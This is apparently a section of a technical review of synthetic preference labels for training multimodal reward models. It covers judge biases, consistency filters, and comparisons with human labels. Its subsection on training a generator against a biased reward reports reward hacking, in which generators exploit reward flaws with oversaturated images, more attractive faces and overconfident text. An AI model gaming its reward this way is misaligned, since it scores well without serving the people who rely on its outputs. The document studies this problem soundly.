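Filtering for agreement makes the bias larger. Suppose a developer samples k independent labels for each pair and keeps the pair only if all k labels agree. If the longer answer wins each sample with probability p, it wins all k with probability p^k, and the shorter answer wins all k with probability (1 − p)^k. Among the kept pairs, the odds that the longer answer wins are [p / (1 − p)]^k. The filter therefore multiplies the log-odds by k, and the reward model learns k × (r + bf).

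| Samples that must agree | Pairs kept | Log-odds for the longer answer | Longer answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.2 | 55% |
| 3 | 26% | 0.6 | 65% |
| 8 | 1% | 1.6 | 83% |

Requiring the same winner in both orders has the same effect as setting k = 2. Position effects cancel, and the log-odds double to 0.4.

The filter also multiplies people's real preference for the shorter answer, so the ranking stays the same. Best-of-n selection depends only on the ranking and is unaffected. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores, because developers usually add a penalty for moving the generator far from its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying every score by c has the same effect as dividing the weight of this penalty by c. If a developer filters with three samples and leaves the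 penalty unchanged, the generator can move towards longer answers as if the penalty were a third as strong.

This result depends on the samples being random. If a labelling model gives the same answer every time, every pair passes the filter and the labels stay as biased as before.

Whether a filter helps depends on the kind of error the labelling model makes. Seo (2026), in *When the Judge Acts*, had models choose the best of several generated pictures for 300 prompts about particular cultures. A 4-billion-parameter model picked the first picture 49% of the time, where chance would give 28%, and reordering the pictures changed its choice on 60% of prompts. The choices that stayed the same after reordering were much better than random, but requiring agreement with a weaker second model kept wrong choices. An 8-billion-parameter model had almost no position bias, and filtering out its choices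 that changed after reordering mostly discarded good ones.

### How far the evidence goes

The algebra predicts that any steady bias in the labels will reach the reward model. Researchers have tested some biases much more thoroughly than others:

| Bias | Found in models' judgments | Found in reward models | Followed from synthetic labels into a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Yes, in text, but it varies by task | Yes, in text | Weak evidence |
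| Writing style | Yes, in text | Yes, in text | No |
| Own outputs or model family | Yes, in image captions, but not in some other tasks | Not tested | No |
| Text-only shortcuts | Yes, in VLFeedback | Yes | Yes |
| Visual taste | Some evidence | Yes, with human labels | No |

### Length

Before running the order tests described earlier, Zarei and colleagues measured length bias by having four models compare first drafts of news summaries. The longer draft won about 74% of decided pairs. The researchers then had the summarising models revise each draft until it was within 10% of a target length. The longer summary still won 57% of the time, although the winner was only about one word longer on average. Some of the original 74% may reflect quality, since a longer summary can include more of the article.

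Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in 21 models on MT-Bench, a set of general questions. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most about 0.01, compared with about 0.25 for the uncontrolled summaries. They contrast this with the much larger biases reported in 2023. But GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B were tested in both the MT-Bench and summary studies, so better models can't fully explain the difference. The task or the prompt must matter too, so developers would have to measure length bias on their own prompts.

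Human labels can be just as skewed toward longer answers as model labels. The preferred answer is longer in 59.8% of VLFeedback's model-labelled pairs and in 67.8% of the pairs in RLHF-V, where people corrected models' answers. These figures don't show whether the longer answers were preferred for their length or because they were better in other ways.

Reward models can be biased towards either long or short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026), a text-only study, found length-related bias in every reward model it tested. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones preferred short wrong answers to longer correct ones. Developers had trained the newer models on data curated to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. In the worked example, the right correction for length is to subtract 0.6. Subtracting 1.2 would put the shorter answer ahead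 by 1.0 instead of 0.4.

There is only weak evidence that length bias passes from synthetic labels into a multimodal reward model. In the length-balanced tests by Li, Wen and colleagues, length explained only a small part of what text-only reward models had learned.

### The writing style of stronger models

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language models acting as judges on pairs of text answers that differed in style. The models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and wordy ones 60.1% of the time. People like structure too, so these figures alone do not establish a bias. Stronger evidence is that the models' preferences about vague answers and answers full of jargon differed from people's more than half the time. The study links the models' preferences to imbalances in the training data.

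A corpus that compares different models' answers, such as VLFeedback, could also teach a reward model to favour a stronger model's style, even if every label is right. This is an inference, because none of these studies isolated the effect.

Drawing both candidates from one model, as DT2IT-MRM mostly does, should help. If A and B share a style, f(A) − f(B) is close to zero, and the labelling model's bias toward that style has little effect on the label. But such pairs contain no information about how to compare two styles, so the reward model could still favour one model's style because of something it learned before this training. Answers from the same model also differ in other ways, such as length, which can still bias the labels.

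Nobody has measured how much this remedy helps on its own. DT2IT-MRM's corpus did better than an equal amount of VLFeedback data, but the two also differed in their labelling models, prompts and filters.

### The labelling model's own outputs and family

A model may rate its own answers highly because it is biased or because they are better. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these explanations. Twelve multimodal models each wrote captions for 4,500 images and scored all 54,000 captions, both with and without human captions for reference. The researchers adjusted the average scores for each judge's strictness and then for the quality of each model's captions. If the result for a model's own captions is positive, the model rated them higher than the other judges' scores would suggest.

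Each score measures how far a model's rating of itself stands out from the other judges' ratings, and with 12 judges it cannot exceed about 3.3. All 12 models had positive scores both with and without reference captions. If there were no self-preference, about half should have been negative. InternVL2.5-8B scored 3.02. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.64 with reference captions and 1.84 without, and GPT-4o scored 0.55 with them and 1.08 without. The scores don't measure how many points self-preference adds, so a developer can't use them as the weight b.

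In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a caption that mistook some wood for beehives and described a beekeeper who was not in the picture. It gave this caption a perfect score, while most of the other models gave it less than their average score. Gemini may have favoured its own wording, or it may have misread the picture the same way twice. Either would produce a wrong label that a consistency filter is likely to keep.

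Related models also favoured each other. Of the 12 ratings that four Qwen-based models gave one another, 9 were higher than the other judges' scores would suggest. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, which reuse parts of its training pipeline. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also strongly favoured each other, so using a labelling model from a different company doesn't guarantee neutrality.

Other studies did not find this bias:

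- GPT-OSS-120B judged summaries that included its own, and Zarei and colleagues saw no overall self-preference compared with the other judges.
- *CAREBench* (2026) found no strong pattern of leading models favouring their own family's text responses on child safety.
- *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) had several models judge whether edited pictures looked real. It found no favouritism by company, and Gemini tended to be critical of its own company's pictures.

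Self-preference therefore seems to depend on the task, and style may be part of the reason. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), a text-only study, compares models' scores for their own answers with reference judgments. It identifies writing style and the judge's later training data as two influences on the bias.

Koyama and colleagues reduced self-preference by using a weighted combination of several judges. They fitted the weights to human ratings, so the method still needs some human labels. The table shows the results obtained without reference captions. The last two columns are correlations with human ratings on two caption benchmarks, multiplied by 100.

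| Judge (2026) | Self-preference | Nebula | Flickr8k-Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 1.08 | 56.1 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4o, InternVL2.5 and Eagle2 | 0.45 | 56.6 | 62.7 |
| The same three with LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2 | 0.15 | 56.4 | 59.0 |

The three-model version looks like the better choice because it reduced self-preference by more than half and matched human ratings slightly better on both benchmarks. A cheaper option is to generate the candidates without using the labelling model or related models. Human annotators don't have this bias because they didn't write any of the candidates.

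If GPT-4V favoured its own answers in VLFeedback, the algebra predicts that a reward model trained on the corpus would overrate answers that resemble GPT-4V's. This remains an inference, because none of these studies trained a reward model on the biased scores.

### Text-only shortcuts

Li, Wen and colleagues provide the best evidence that a multimodal reward model picks up biases from a synthetic dataset. They trained a separate InternVL2-8B reward model on each of VLFeedback, RLHF-V and POVID, then tested every model on all three datasets. The models averaged 91.4% accuracy on new pairs from the dataset they were trained on and 68.1% on pairs from the other two.

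The researchers also trained reward models with pictures and removed the pictures only for testing. Accuracy fell by just 4.6 points on VLFeedback and 2.7 points on RLHF-V, so the models had learned to do most of the task without using the pictures.

To find out whether the shortcuts caused the failures on other datasets, the researchers trained a text-only version of each reward model. They used it to divide the pairs from the other datasets into those it got right and those it got wrong. The full model was on average 39.5 points more accurate on the first group than on the second, with gaps ranging from 14.2 to 57.5 points. Some pairs are hard for both models, which would produce part of this gap, but its size still suggests that the full model relied heavily on the same cues as the text-only version.

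More data of the same kind barely helped, which is consistent with the algebra. A reward model trained on 3,000 instructions from VLFeedback reached 78.8% accuracy on the other two datasets, and one trained on all 79,000 reached 79.3%. Dividing each image into more pieces to capture finer detail somewhat improved the models trained on POVID and RLHF-V. Larger models were more accurate but still used the shortcuts.

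POVID shows that a text-only shortcut can arise without labelling errors. It argues that wording is easier to learn than fine visual detail. Better labels would not fix this, so developers have to change the preference pairs or the training.

Li, Wen and colleagues changed the training. They trained the full model and its text-only twin side by side and multiplied the full model's loss on each pair by

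weight = text-only loss / (text-only loss + full loss).

Suppose the full model's loss on a pair is 0.30. If the twin gives the right answer a probability of 95%, its loss is 0.05 and the weight is 0.15. If it gives the right answer a probability of only 15%, its loss is 1.90 and the weight is 0.86. Training therefore concentrates on pairs that cannot be judged from the text alone. Developers discard the twin after training, so using the reward model requires no extra computation.

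Reweighting raised average accuracy on the other datasets from 68.1% to 78.5% and lowered it on the training dataset from 91.4% to 90.2%. Versions with 2 and 4 billion parameters gained less on the other datasets, at 6.4 and 6.8 points.

The researchers also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 answers from InternVL2-8B:

| Reward model's training data | Method | MM-Vet | LLaVA-Bench | MMHal-V |
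|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 43.4 | 73.3 | 3.26 |
| VLFeedback | Standard | 49.0 | 80.5 | 3.70 |
| | Reweighted | 50.2 | 84.7 | 3.74 |
| POVID | Standard | 46.7 | 69.6 | 3.43 |
| | Reweighted | 47.3 | 73.8 | 3.71 |
| RLHF-V | Standard | 39.9 | 73.1 | 3.55 |
| | Reweighted | 44.5 | 79.6 | 3.61 |

Choosing answers with two of the standard reward models lowered scores below those of unselected answers, on LLaVA-Bench for the POVID model and on MM-Vet for the RLHF-V model. Reweighting raised both scores above that level. GPT-4o graded all the answers, so the results may partly reflect its preferences.

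Reweighting may also give wrong labels more influence. A wrong label usually raises both losses, which gives the pair a weight of around 0.5, more than three times that of the easy pair in the example. The method is therefore probably safest on a corpus with few persistent errors.

### Visual taste

Several studies suggest that multimodal models rate pictures by somewhat different standards from people. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini and Qwen3-VL-32B rated the visual quality of 168 generated pictures. Their ratings were compared with an automatic predictor of how attractive people find a picture. The correlation was 0.68 for GPT-5, 0.64 for Qwen3-VL and 0.55 for Gemini, compared with 0.50 for human ratings. The models may favour conventionally attractive pictures more than people do, but noise in the human ratings could also explain their lower correlation.

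*ImagenWorld* (2026) found that a multimodal model agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other on whether a picture matched its prompt and how attractive it was. But the model was too lenient about defects such as unreadable text, glitches at the edges of objects and misaligned layouts. A reward model trained on such labels would presumably learn to tolerate these defects.

Models can also favour one option when people see no difference. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026) asked people and models which of two pictures gave stronger evidence of a cultural value. In 30 of the 60 pairs, most people called the two about the same, while most models did so in only 5. The models agreed with each other on 74% of pairs, more than the human annotators did (54%). When people see no difference, r(A) − r(B) is close to zero, so even a slight bias can decide the label. If the models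 break these ties the same way each time, a consistency filter will keep the labels.

The evidence that visual taste reaches reward models comes from human labels. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026), 47 people ranked sets of four faces. They believed that all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Comparing only the real photographs in each set largely removed differences in image quality. People still tended to give higher ranks to the faces they found more attractive, even when asked to judge image quality, and the effect was larger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

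The researchers then edited 40 facial attributes one at a time and measured how the scores of five reward models changed. For four of the five, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score: 0.68 for HPSv2.1, 0.64 for PickScore, 0.52 for HPSv3 and 0.49 for MPS. The correlation was 0.30 for ImageReward, possibly because its annotators were instructed to put more weight on accuracy and image quality. CLIP, an image-and-text model that several of these reward models build on, did not show the same pattern, so preference training is the likely source. However, the researchers did not check the original labels for this bias.

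*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested a broader preference for conventional beauty. It used 300 purpose-written prompts asking for deliberately unattractive effects, such as poor lighting or clashing colours. For each prompt, a model had to choose between a picture made from it and one made from a plain version without those effects. Qwen3-VL-235B supplied the reference labels, which agreed well with human ratings (weighted kappa 0.80).

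| Model | Picked the picture that fitted the prompt |
|---|---|
| BLIP (no preference training) | 96.5% |
| CLIP (no preference training) | 91.3% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 85.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

HPSv3 usually scored the prettier picture above the one the user had asked for. Guo and colleagues argue that its developers' strict filter for annotator agreement discards the disagreements that would reveal unconventional tastes. Their argument fits the algebra, in which filtering for agreement strengthens any preference the labellers share. But HPSv3 also differs from HPSv2.1 in other ways, so this doesn't prove that the filter is responsible.

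GPT-5-Chat did far better than HPSv3 on this test, so its labels might have less of this bias than human annotators' labels, at least when the instructions emphasise the prompt.

Human annotators may also share a taste that is wrong for the task. HPSv2.1 was trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of generated images. In *TASTE* (2026), it did better than any other system tested on pairs of graphic designs, but it matched the majority of five professional designers on only 54.3% of them.

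The closest evidence for synthetic labels comes from Chen and colleagues, who in 2024 tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on feedback from different judges and had people rank the resulting pictures. The human rankings broadly followed the judges' accuracy on the benchmark. Differences between labellers can therefore affect the generator, but the experiment did not trace any particular preference from a judge to the generator.

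### Training a generator against a biased reward model

Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in a reward to score highly without producing better outputs. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists examples in images and video, including oversaturated colours, blank images, motionless clips and gigantic text overlays.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator, Janus-Pro-1B, against several rewards. With HPS, a reward model based on human labels, the pictures became vivid and oversaturated, and objects matched the prompt less well. After about 1,200 steps, the quality measures began to collapse. With an object detector as the reward, the generator instead produced simple, object-centred scenes. Combining the two rewards helped only partly.

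Distorted objects and duplicated limbs appeared whichever reward the generator was trained on. To find out why, the researchers collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one had such defects. HPS scored the clean picture higher in 53% of pairs, hardly better than chance, and ImageReward did so in 68%. Training on these scores therefore gave a generator little signal to avoid defects.

To correct this, the researchers added a second reward based only on defects. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B instructions refined on about 200 labelled pictures and used its estimated probability that a picture was free of defects as the reward. This reward was right on 80% of the pairs. Adding it to HPS raised a benchmark score for realism from 0.45 to 0.58 but lowered the score for aesthetics from 0.61 to 0.55. HPS alone had raised realism from 0.36 to 0.45, so a flawed reward can still improve a generator on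 average.

A reward model's bias toward attractive faces can override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues prompted image generators with "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted the starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The predicted attractiveness of faces from one generator, PixArt-α, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. In separate experiments that tuned the generators, the faces became younger and more female.

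Guo and colleagues found a similar effect on emotion. A version of the image generator Flux trained partly on HPSv2.1 produced happy faces more reliably than the standard version (0.61 versus 0.50), but angry faces less reliably (0.27 versus 0.51).

Mannering and colleagues also tried to remove the bias from the scores by estimating each face's attractiveness and subtracting a fitted amount from the reward. For HPSv3 and pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this lowered the correlation between attractiveness and score from 0.33 to 0.09. They did not train a generator on the corrected scores, and a generator trained that way may exploit another flaw instead.

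Lamparth and colleagues showed this in text. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training left both at their original levels. The likely reason is that the penalty discouraged hedging, and reward models tend to favour confident answers.

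They also proved that no score on a fixed set of test answers can reliably distinguish a real correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere, even if the tester knows the true reward. The problem appears only in the answers that a generator produces after training on the corrected reward. They reviewed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to rule it out. They recommend testing the corrected reward on at least two different generators, using best-of-n selection or a short period of reinforcement learning, and measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness. For pictures, the equivalent would be to track features such as saturation, defects and the attractiveness of faces.

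## Models trained on synthetic labels compared with models trained on human labels

Synthetic labels could be the better choice for a developer even if they have every bias described above, because human labels are also biased and cost far more. To find out whether they are better, researchers have to train one model on each kind of label and compare the results.

### What a fair comparison needs

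Researchers can isolate the effect of the labels by having people and a labelling model judge the same pairs of outputs for the same prompts, then training one copy of a model on each set of labels with the same settings. If the prompts or outputs differ, one copy may score higher because its training data resembles the test or contains better writing, regardless of who labelled it.

Researchers also have to choose whether to compare the labels at equal numbers of pairs, which tests label quality, or at equal spending, which tests value for money. The two comparisons can give different results. For example, training on 10,000 human labels may work better than training on 10,000 synthetic ones, even if $1,000 of synthetic labels works better than $1,000 of human labels.

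People should then judge the trained models, preferably people who did not label the training data. If the labelling model were the judge and had a length bias, for example, it would rate the longer answers its labels had encouraged as an improvement. A third copy, trained on the same pairs with random labels, would show how much of any gain comes from the labels.

The study that comes closest is text-only: *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), in which Lee and colleagues trained models on equal numbers of human and AI labels. The others meet fewer of the conditions:

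| Study | Medium | Kept equal | Judge of the result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | Text | Tasks, number of labels | People | Text only, 2023 models |
| Chen and colleagues, 2024 | Pictures | Starting generator, training method | People | Human labels used only through a reward model |
| Banerjee and colleagues, 2026 | Text | Money, starting models, training settings | Another model | Different prompts and candidates |
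| DT2IT-MRM, 2026 | Images with text | Number of pairs | Benchmarks | Different prompts and candidates |
| VisionPrefer, 2024 | Pictures | Test sets | Human-labelled test sets, people | Different amounts of data, prompts and candidates |

### Equal numbers of labels, judged by people

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, human evaluators preferred the model trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. They preferred the model trained on human labels to the starting model 73% and 64% of the time. When they compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained on AI labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for dialogue. On a third task, 88% of that model's responses were harmless, compared with 76% for the model trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model.

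Both trained models wrote longer responses than the starting model, which may have swayed the evaluators, but they still beat the starting model after a correction for length. Even a labelling model no larger than the model in training produced a 68% win rate on summaries. These results are good evidence that synthetic labels can match human ones on ordinary text tasks, but little evidence about labels that depend on reading a picture correctly.

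The nearest equivalent for pictures is the experiment by Chen and colleagues, who used DPO to tune six copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Five learned from the judgments of general multimodal models, and the sixth from those of HPS-v2.1, a reward model trained on human labels. People then ranked the six generators' pictures for 100 prompts in each category. The table gives the average ranks, where lower is better:

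| Source of the judgments (2024) | Match with the prompt | Safety | Demographic bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 | 2.35 | 2.39 | 2.21 |
| GPT-4o | 2.50 | 1.89 | 2.10 |
| Gemini Ultra | 2.54 | 1.64 | 2.44 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.62 | 2.10 | 2.86 |
| GPT-4 Vision | 2.68 | 1.94 | 2.57 |
| InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 2.70 |

HPS-v2.1 came first on matching the prompt and last on safety. The weak safety result fits the VisionPrefer experiments, in which asking the labelling model about harm accounted for most of the difference. Six ranks without ties would average 3.5, but these columns average between 2.1 and 2.6, so the evaluators must have tied many pictures, and small gaps in the table mean little. The experiment does not test human labels directly, because HPS-v2.1 may pass on its own errors along with the preferences of the people whose labels it was trained on.

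### What a fixed budget buys

Banerjee and colleagues asked in November 2026 which kind of label a developer with a fixed budget should buy. Their text-only study covers helpful conversation and summarizing Reddit posts. They trained Olmo-3-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on each kind of label.

The human data came from three existing helpfulness datasets (HelpSteer3, Anthropic's helpfulness data and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, or SHP) and one for summarization, the comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 project. To make the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model took on randomly chosen personas and wrote conversations or posts, then two candidate responses for each. Qwen-3-32B judged every pair 32 times in random order, and the majority vote became the label. On average, 92% of votes agreed with the majority on helpfulness pairs and 88% on summarization pairs.

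Those repeated votes account for about 99% of the cost of the synthetic data. Even so, synthetic pairs were far cheaper than human ones, which the researchers priced at $1.30 each:

| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summarization pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 | about 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 | about 51,500 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

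For each budget, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses and then ran DPO on the pairs. They ran this procedure twice, with different random seeds. The win rate is the share of 2,048 test prompts on which a judge preferred the trained model's response to the response people preferred in the original dataset.

The judge, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, did not label the training data, but it may share some of Qwen's preferences. Two of the researchers checked it on 50 comparisons per task. On helpfulness, it agreed with one 72% of the time and the other 76%, and they agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summarization, it agreed with them 78% and 66% of the time, but they agreed with each other only 60% of the time (kappa 0.21). With 50 comparisons, any of these rates could be off by more than ten points.

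Synthetic data brought most of its improvement in helpfulness within the first few hundred dollars of spending. More spending added little, and at $1,000 Olmo's win rate fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, while the share of its responses that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Models trained on HelpSteer3 stayed close to their untrained level up to $1,000. At $13,000, they overtook the best synthetic result for Llama and Qwen, but not for Olmo.

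Banerjee and colleagues estimated that human data needed roughly 100 times the budget of synthetic data to catch up. But $13,000 for human data is only 33 to 65 times the $200 to $400 for synthetic data. They tried no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may catch up at less than $13,000.

In summarization, models trained on human labels never matched those trained on synthetic labels. Llama's best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. Qwen's win rate was 41% before training on human data. It fell to 20% with 230 pairs, recovered to 42% with 6,000, and reached 53% with 12,000, which cost $15,600.

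For helpfulness, human labels compare better per pair than per dollar. Even the smallest synthetic budget bought about as many helpfulness pairs as the largest human budget. For Llama and Qwen, 10,000 human pairs beat the best synthetic result, so the human data was at least as good per pair and lost at lower budgets because of its price. For summarization, price is probably not the whole explanation, since most of the synthetic gain came from about the first 5,200 pairs.

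The difference may come from the text rather than the labels. The first training step teaches a model to copy the preferred responses, so a model trained on the 2020 data learns to write like the summaries of that time, while the synthetic summaries came from a much newer model. The judge's instructions also put heavy weight on format and brevity. Models trained on synthetic data wrote shorter responses on both tasks, averaging 92 tokens for summaries against 213 for models trained on human data, so longer answers do not explain their wins.

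The researchers modelled their synthetic conversations on Anthropic's dataset, which also supplied the test prompts. This resemblance could have helped, but it does not seem to be enough either, because training on Anthropic's own human-labelled pairs worked less well than training on HelpSteer3. Relabelling the human datasets' pairs with Qwen-3-32B would separate the effect of the labels from the effect of the text.

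SHP was the worst human source and left all three models below their untrained level. Its preferences come from Reddit votes, not from people labelling pairs for this purpose. A comment counts as preferred if it outscored an earlier comment on the same post, but people also upvote jokes and comments that are more visible. Forum comments also read differently from an assistant's answers. Restricting the data to four question-and-answer forums, requiring a clear gap in votes and taking one pair per post did not fix the problem.

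The results also depend on the price of human labels. The conclusions held when human labels cost $1.00 to $1.60 a pair. But at $0.10 a pair, the low end of what was paid for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 10,000 human pairs would cost $1,000, and human data would look competitive much earlier. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), puts 2026 prices at $1 to more than $10 for human preference data and under a cent for a frontier model's label.

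The same book gives a rule of thumb that human labels have high noise and low bias, while synthetic labels have low noise and high bias. The helpfulness curves fit this rule, since more data can average out noise but not bias. The curves would also look like this if one small generator had stopped producing new content, which is the explanation Banerjee and colleagues favour.

### A vision-language judge trained on its own output

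Some researchers have dropped human preference labels from multimodal reward modelling altogether. For example, Lin and colleagues trained the self-improving judge described earlier, released in December 2025, on pairs that the model had made itself and judged correctly in both orders. The pairs came from about 100,000 single-image prompts from LLaVA-OneVision, with at most 10,000 from any one source. Some inserted errors were large, such as changing a downtown of glass skyscrapers 40 to 50 storeys high into a suburb of colonial buildings with 10 to 15. The researchers fine-tuned the model on its written reasoning as well as its verdicts, and used each new version to judge the next round.

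The judge's average rose on both benchmarks, but the results by category are less impressive:

| Category | Before | After four rounds | Llama-3.2-90B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench: general | 29.7% | 50.3% | 42.6% | 49.1% |
| VL-RewardBench: hallucination | 30.4% | 51.4% | 57.3% | 67.6% |
| VL-RewardBench: reasoning | 54.9% | 59.6% | 61.7% | 70.5% |
| Multimodal RewardBench: general | 59.0% | 59.1% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
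| Multimodal RewardBench: reasoning | 51.7% | 53.1% | 54.7% | 64.9% |
| Multimodal RewardBench: safety | 31.7% | 32.9% | 51.9% | 66.8% |
| Multimodal RewardBench: short visual questions | 56.5% | 68.9% | 77.1% | 87.2% |

Random guessing scores 50% on VL-RewardBench, so the judge's largest gains there brought it from well below chance to about chance. It beat GPT-4o only in the general category. On safety it stayed far below chance, probably because its training pairs included no harmful or biased answers. In a blind check of 20 examples, the judge's reasoning was better in a later round in 55% of cases and better in an early round in 10%, which suggests real but modest progress.

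A reward model trained on human labels does no better on this benchmark. *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists a category average of 51.0% for MM-RLHF-Reward, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the human-labelled MM-RLHF corpus. The two systems started from different base models, so comparing their scores is a poor test of their labels. MM-RLHF's labels also worked much better on the MM-RLHF project's own benchmark.

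People also contributed to the self-trained judge in less visible ways. Meta had already tuned the starting model with human feedback. Lin and colleagues decided when to stop training by using scores on the same two benchmarks on which they report results, and people had labelled or checked much of both. A developer in a new field without a labelled benchmark would need another way to decide when to stop.

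### A reward model built from altered captions

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (October 2026) takes a cheaper route, with no labelling model at all:

1. Take captions of web images from the PixMo dataset as the preferred outputs.
2. Make a worse version of each with a simple program. Most edits change a colour, number, size or spatial word, so "two brown horses beside a red fence" might get a blue fence. Others reorder the sentences, attach the end of another caption, or swap in a different image's caption.
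3. Run the image and each caption through Qwen3-VL, whose weights stay frozen, and average the model's internal activations over the words of the caption at one intermediate layer. Call the result h.
4. Train a single vector of weights, w, so that the score w · h is higher for real captions than for altered ones.

The training uses the Bradley-Terry loss in batches of eight, comparing every real caption with every altered one:

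loss = average of −log sigmoid(0.1 × [score(real caption i) − score(altered caption j)]).

For the smallest version, w has only 2,048 numbers. The program builds 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

Inserted errors made poor training data in POVID because the added details made the rejected answer easy to identify. Here most edits swap a word and keep the caption's length and style, which removes many such cues. Two variants lacked this control. In one, the rejected caption always came from another image, and a fully fine-tuned model reached 99% accuracy in training but did slightly worse on Multimodal RewardBench than the untrained model. The other paired human captions with model-written ones, and accuracy on that benchmark was 36%, apparently because the reward model had learned to recognise human authors.

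The largest version, with 32 billion frozen parameters, scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, where GPT-4o scored 65.8%. The two were about level on Multimodal RewardBench (73.3% and 72.8%) and its successor (59.9% and 59.7%). GPT-4o is now an older model, and in tests by Jwa and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on about 75% of VL-RewardBench. On the successor to Multimodal RewardBench, asking the frozen Qwen3-VL model to compare the outputs gave 64.6%, nearly five points more than the trained version scored, though it takes more computation.

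The 32B version's results by category reflect its training pairs, which taught it to spot changed facts but helped little with choosing between two accurate answers. It beat GPT-4o on correctness (72.6% versus 62.6%) and short visual questions (91.1% versus 87.2%), where one answer usually contains a false statement. It did worse than GPT-4o on general preference (63.6% versus 69.0%), knowledge and coding, and scored only 47.5% on VL-RewardBench's general category.

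The safety scores are an artifact of answer length. On the bias questions in Multimodal RewardBench, the 2B version was 99.8% accurate and the 8B version 18.7%. The 2B version rated longer answers lower, while the 8B version rated them higher. This category makes the 2B version look better overall (70.8% versus 65.9%), although it is worse on the five categories that the study considers meaningful (60.2% versus 65.8%).

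The study also compares its pairs with an equal number from RLAIF-V, but RLAIF-V's labels come from models too, so this does not compare synthetic labels with human ones. With the main model frozen, training on altered captions gave 3 to 4 points more on those five categories, though the altered captions were more than twice as long. Fine-tuning the whole 2B model on RLAIF-V gave 61.3%, compared with 58.4% for the frozen model with altered captions.

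No one labelled preferences for this reward model, but it still depended on human data. People wrote the original captions and produced text and images that shaped Qwen3-VL. The researchers also chose the layer by its accuracy on the labelled pairs in Multimodal RewardBench, and in the 4B version the chosen layer scored 5.8 points higher than the last one. They therefore treat that benchmark as development data and use the other two as tests.

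*MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) raised a multimodal reward model's VL-RewardBench score from 66.6% to 75.9% "without requiring additional multimodal preference annotations". The method trains first on text preferences from a labelled collection of about a million, then on captions in place of images, and finally on labelled multimodal pairs. It reduces the need for new multimodal labels but still uses existing ones.

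### Does benchmark accuracy predict usefulness?

Most of the multimodal results above are benchmark scores, which matter only if they predict how well a reward model selects another model's outputs or helps train that model. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* cites some evidence that they do: a correlation above 0.9 between generative judges' accuracy on VL-RewardBench and the accuracy of the answers they select on a test of difficult questions about images.

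In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the rank correlation between six judges' benchmark accuracy (excluding ties) and people's ranking of the tuned generators was 0.83 on safety but only 0.31 on matching the prompt. InternVL was third on the benchmark, but people ranked its generator last. The judges' accuracy ranged from 41% to 100% on safety but only from 56% to 70% on matching the prompt. The benchmark may therefore predict large differences better than small ones, though six judges are too few to be sure.

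Text-only studies also find that reward models with similar scores can behave very differently in training:

- *R-Align* (2026) used two reward models with comparable benchmark accuracy to train Qwen3-8B. The reward rose steadily with both, but the trained model kept improving with one and collapsed with the other.
- *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that a higher score on RewardBench, a text benchmark, did not always lead to a better chat model. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model encouraged longer answers, while the 72-billion-parameter one kept length much more stable.
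- *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that accuracy counts every misranked pair equally, although some mistakes do no harm in reinforcement learning. Weighting mistakes by their harm usually improved the correlation with the trained model's performance, but it could still be weak.

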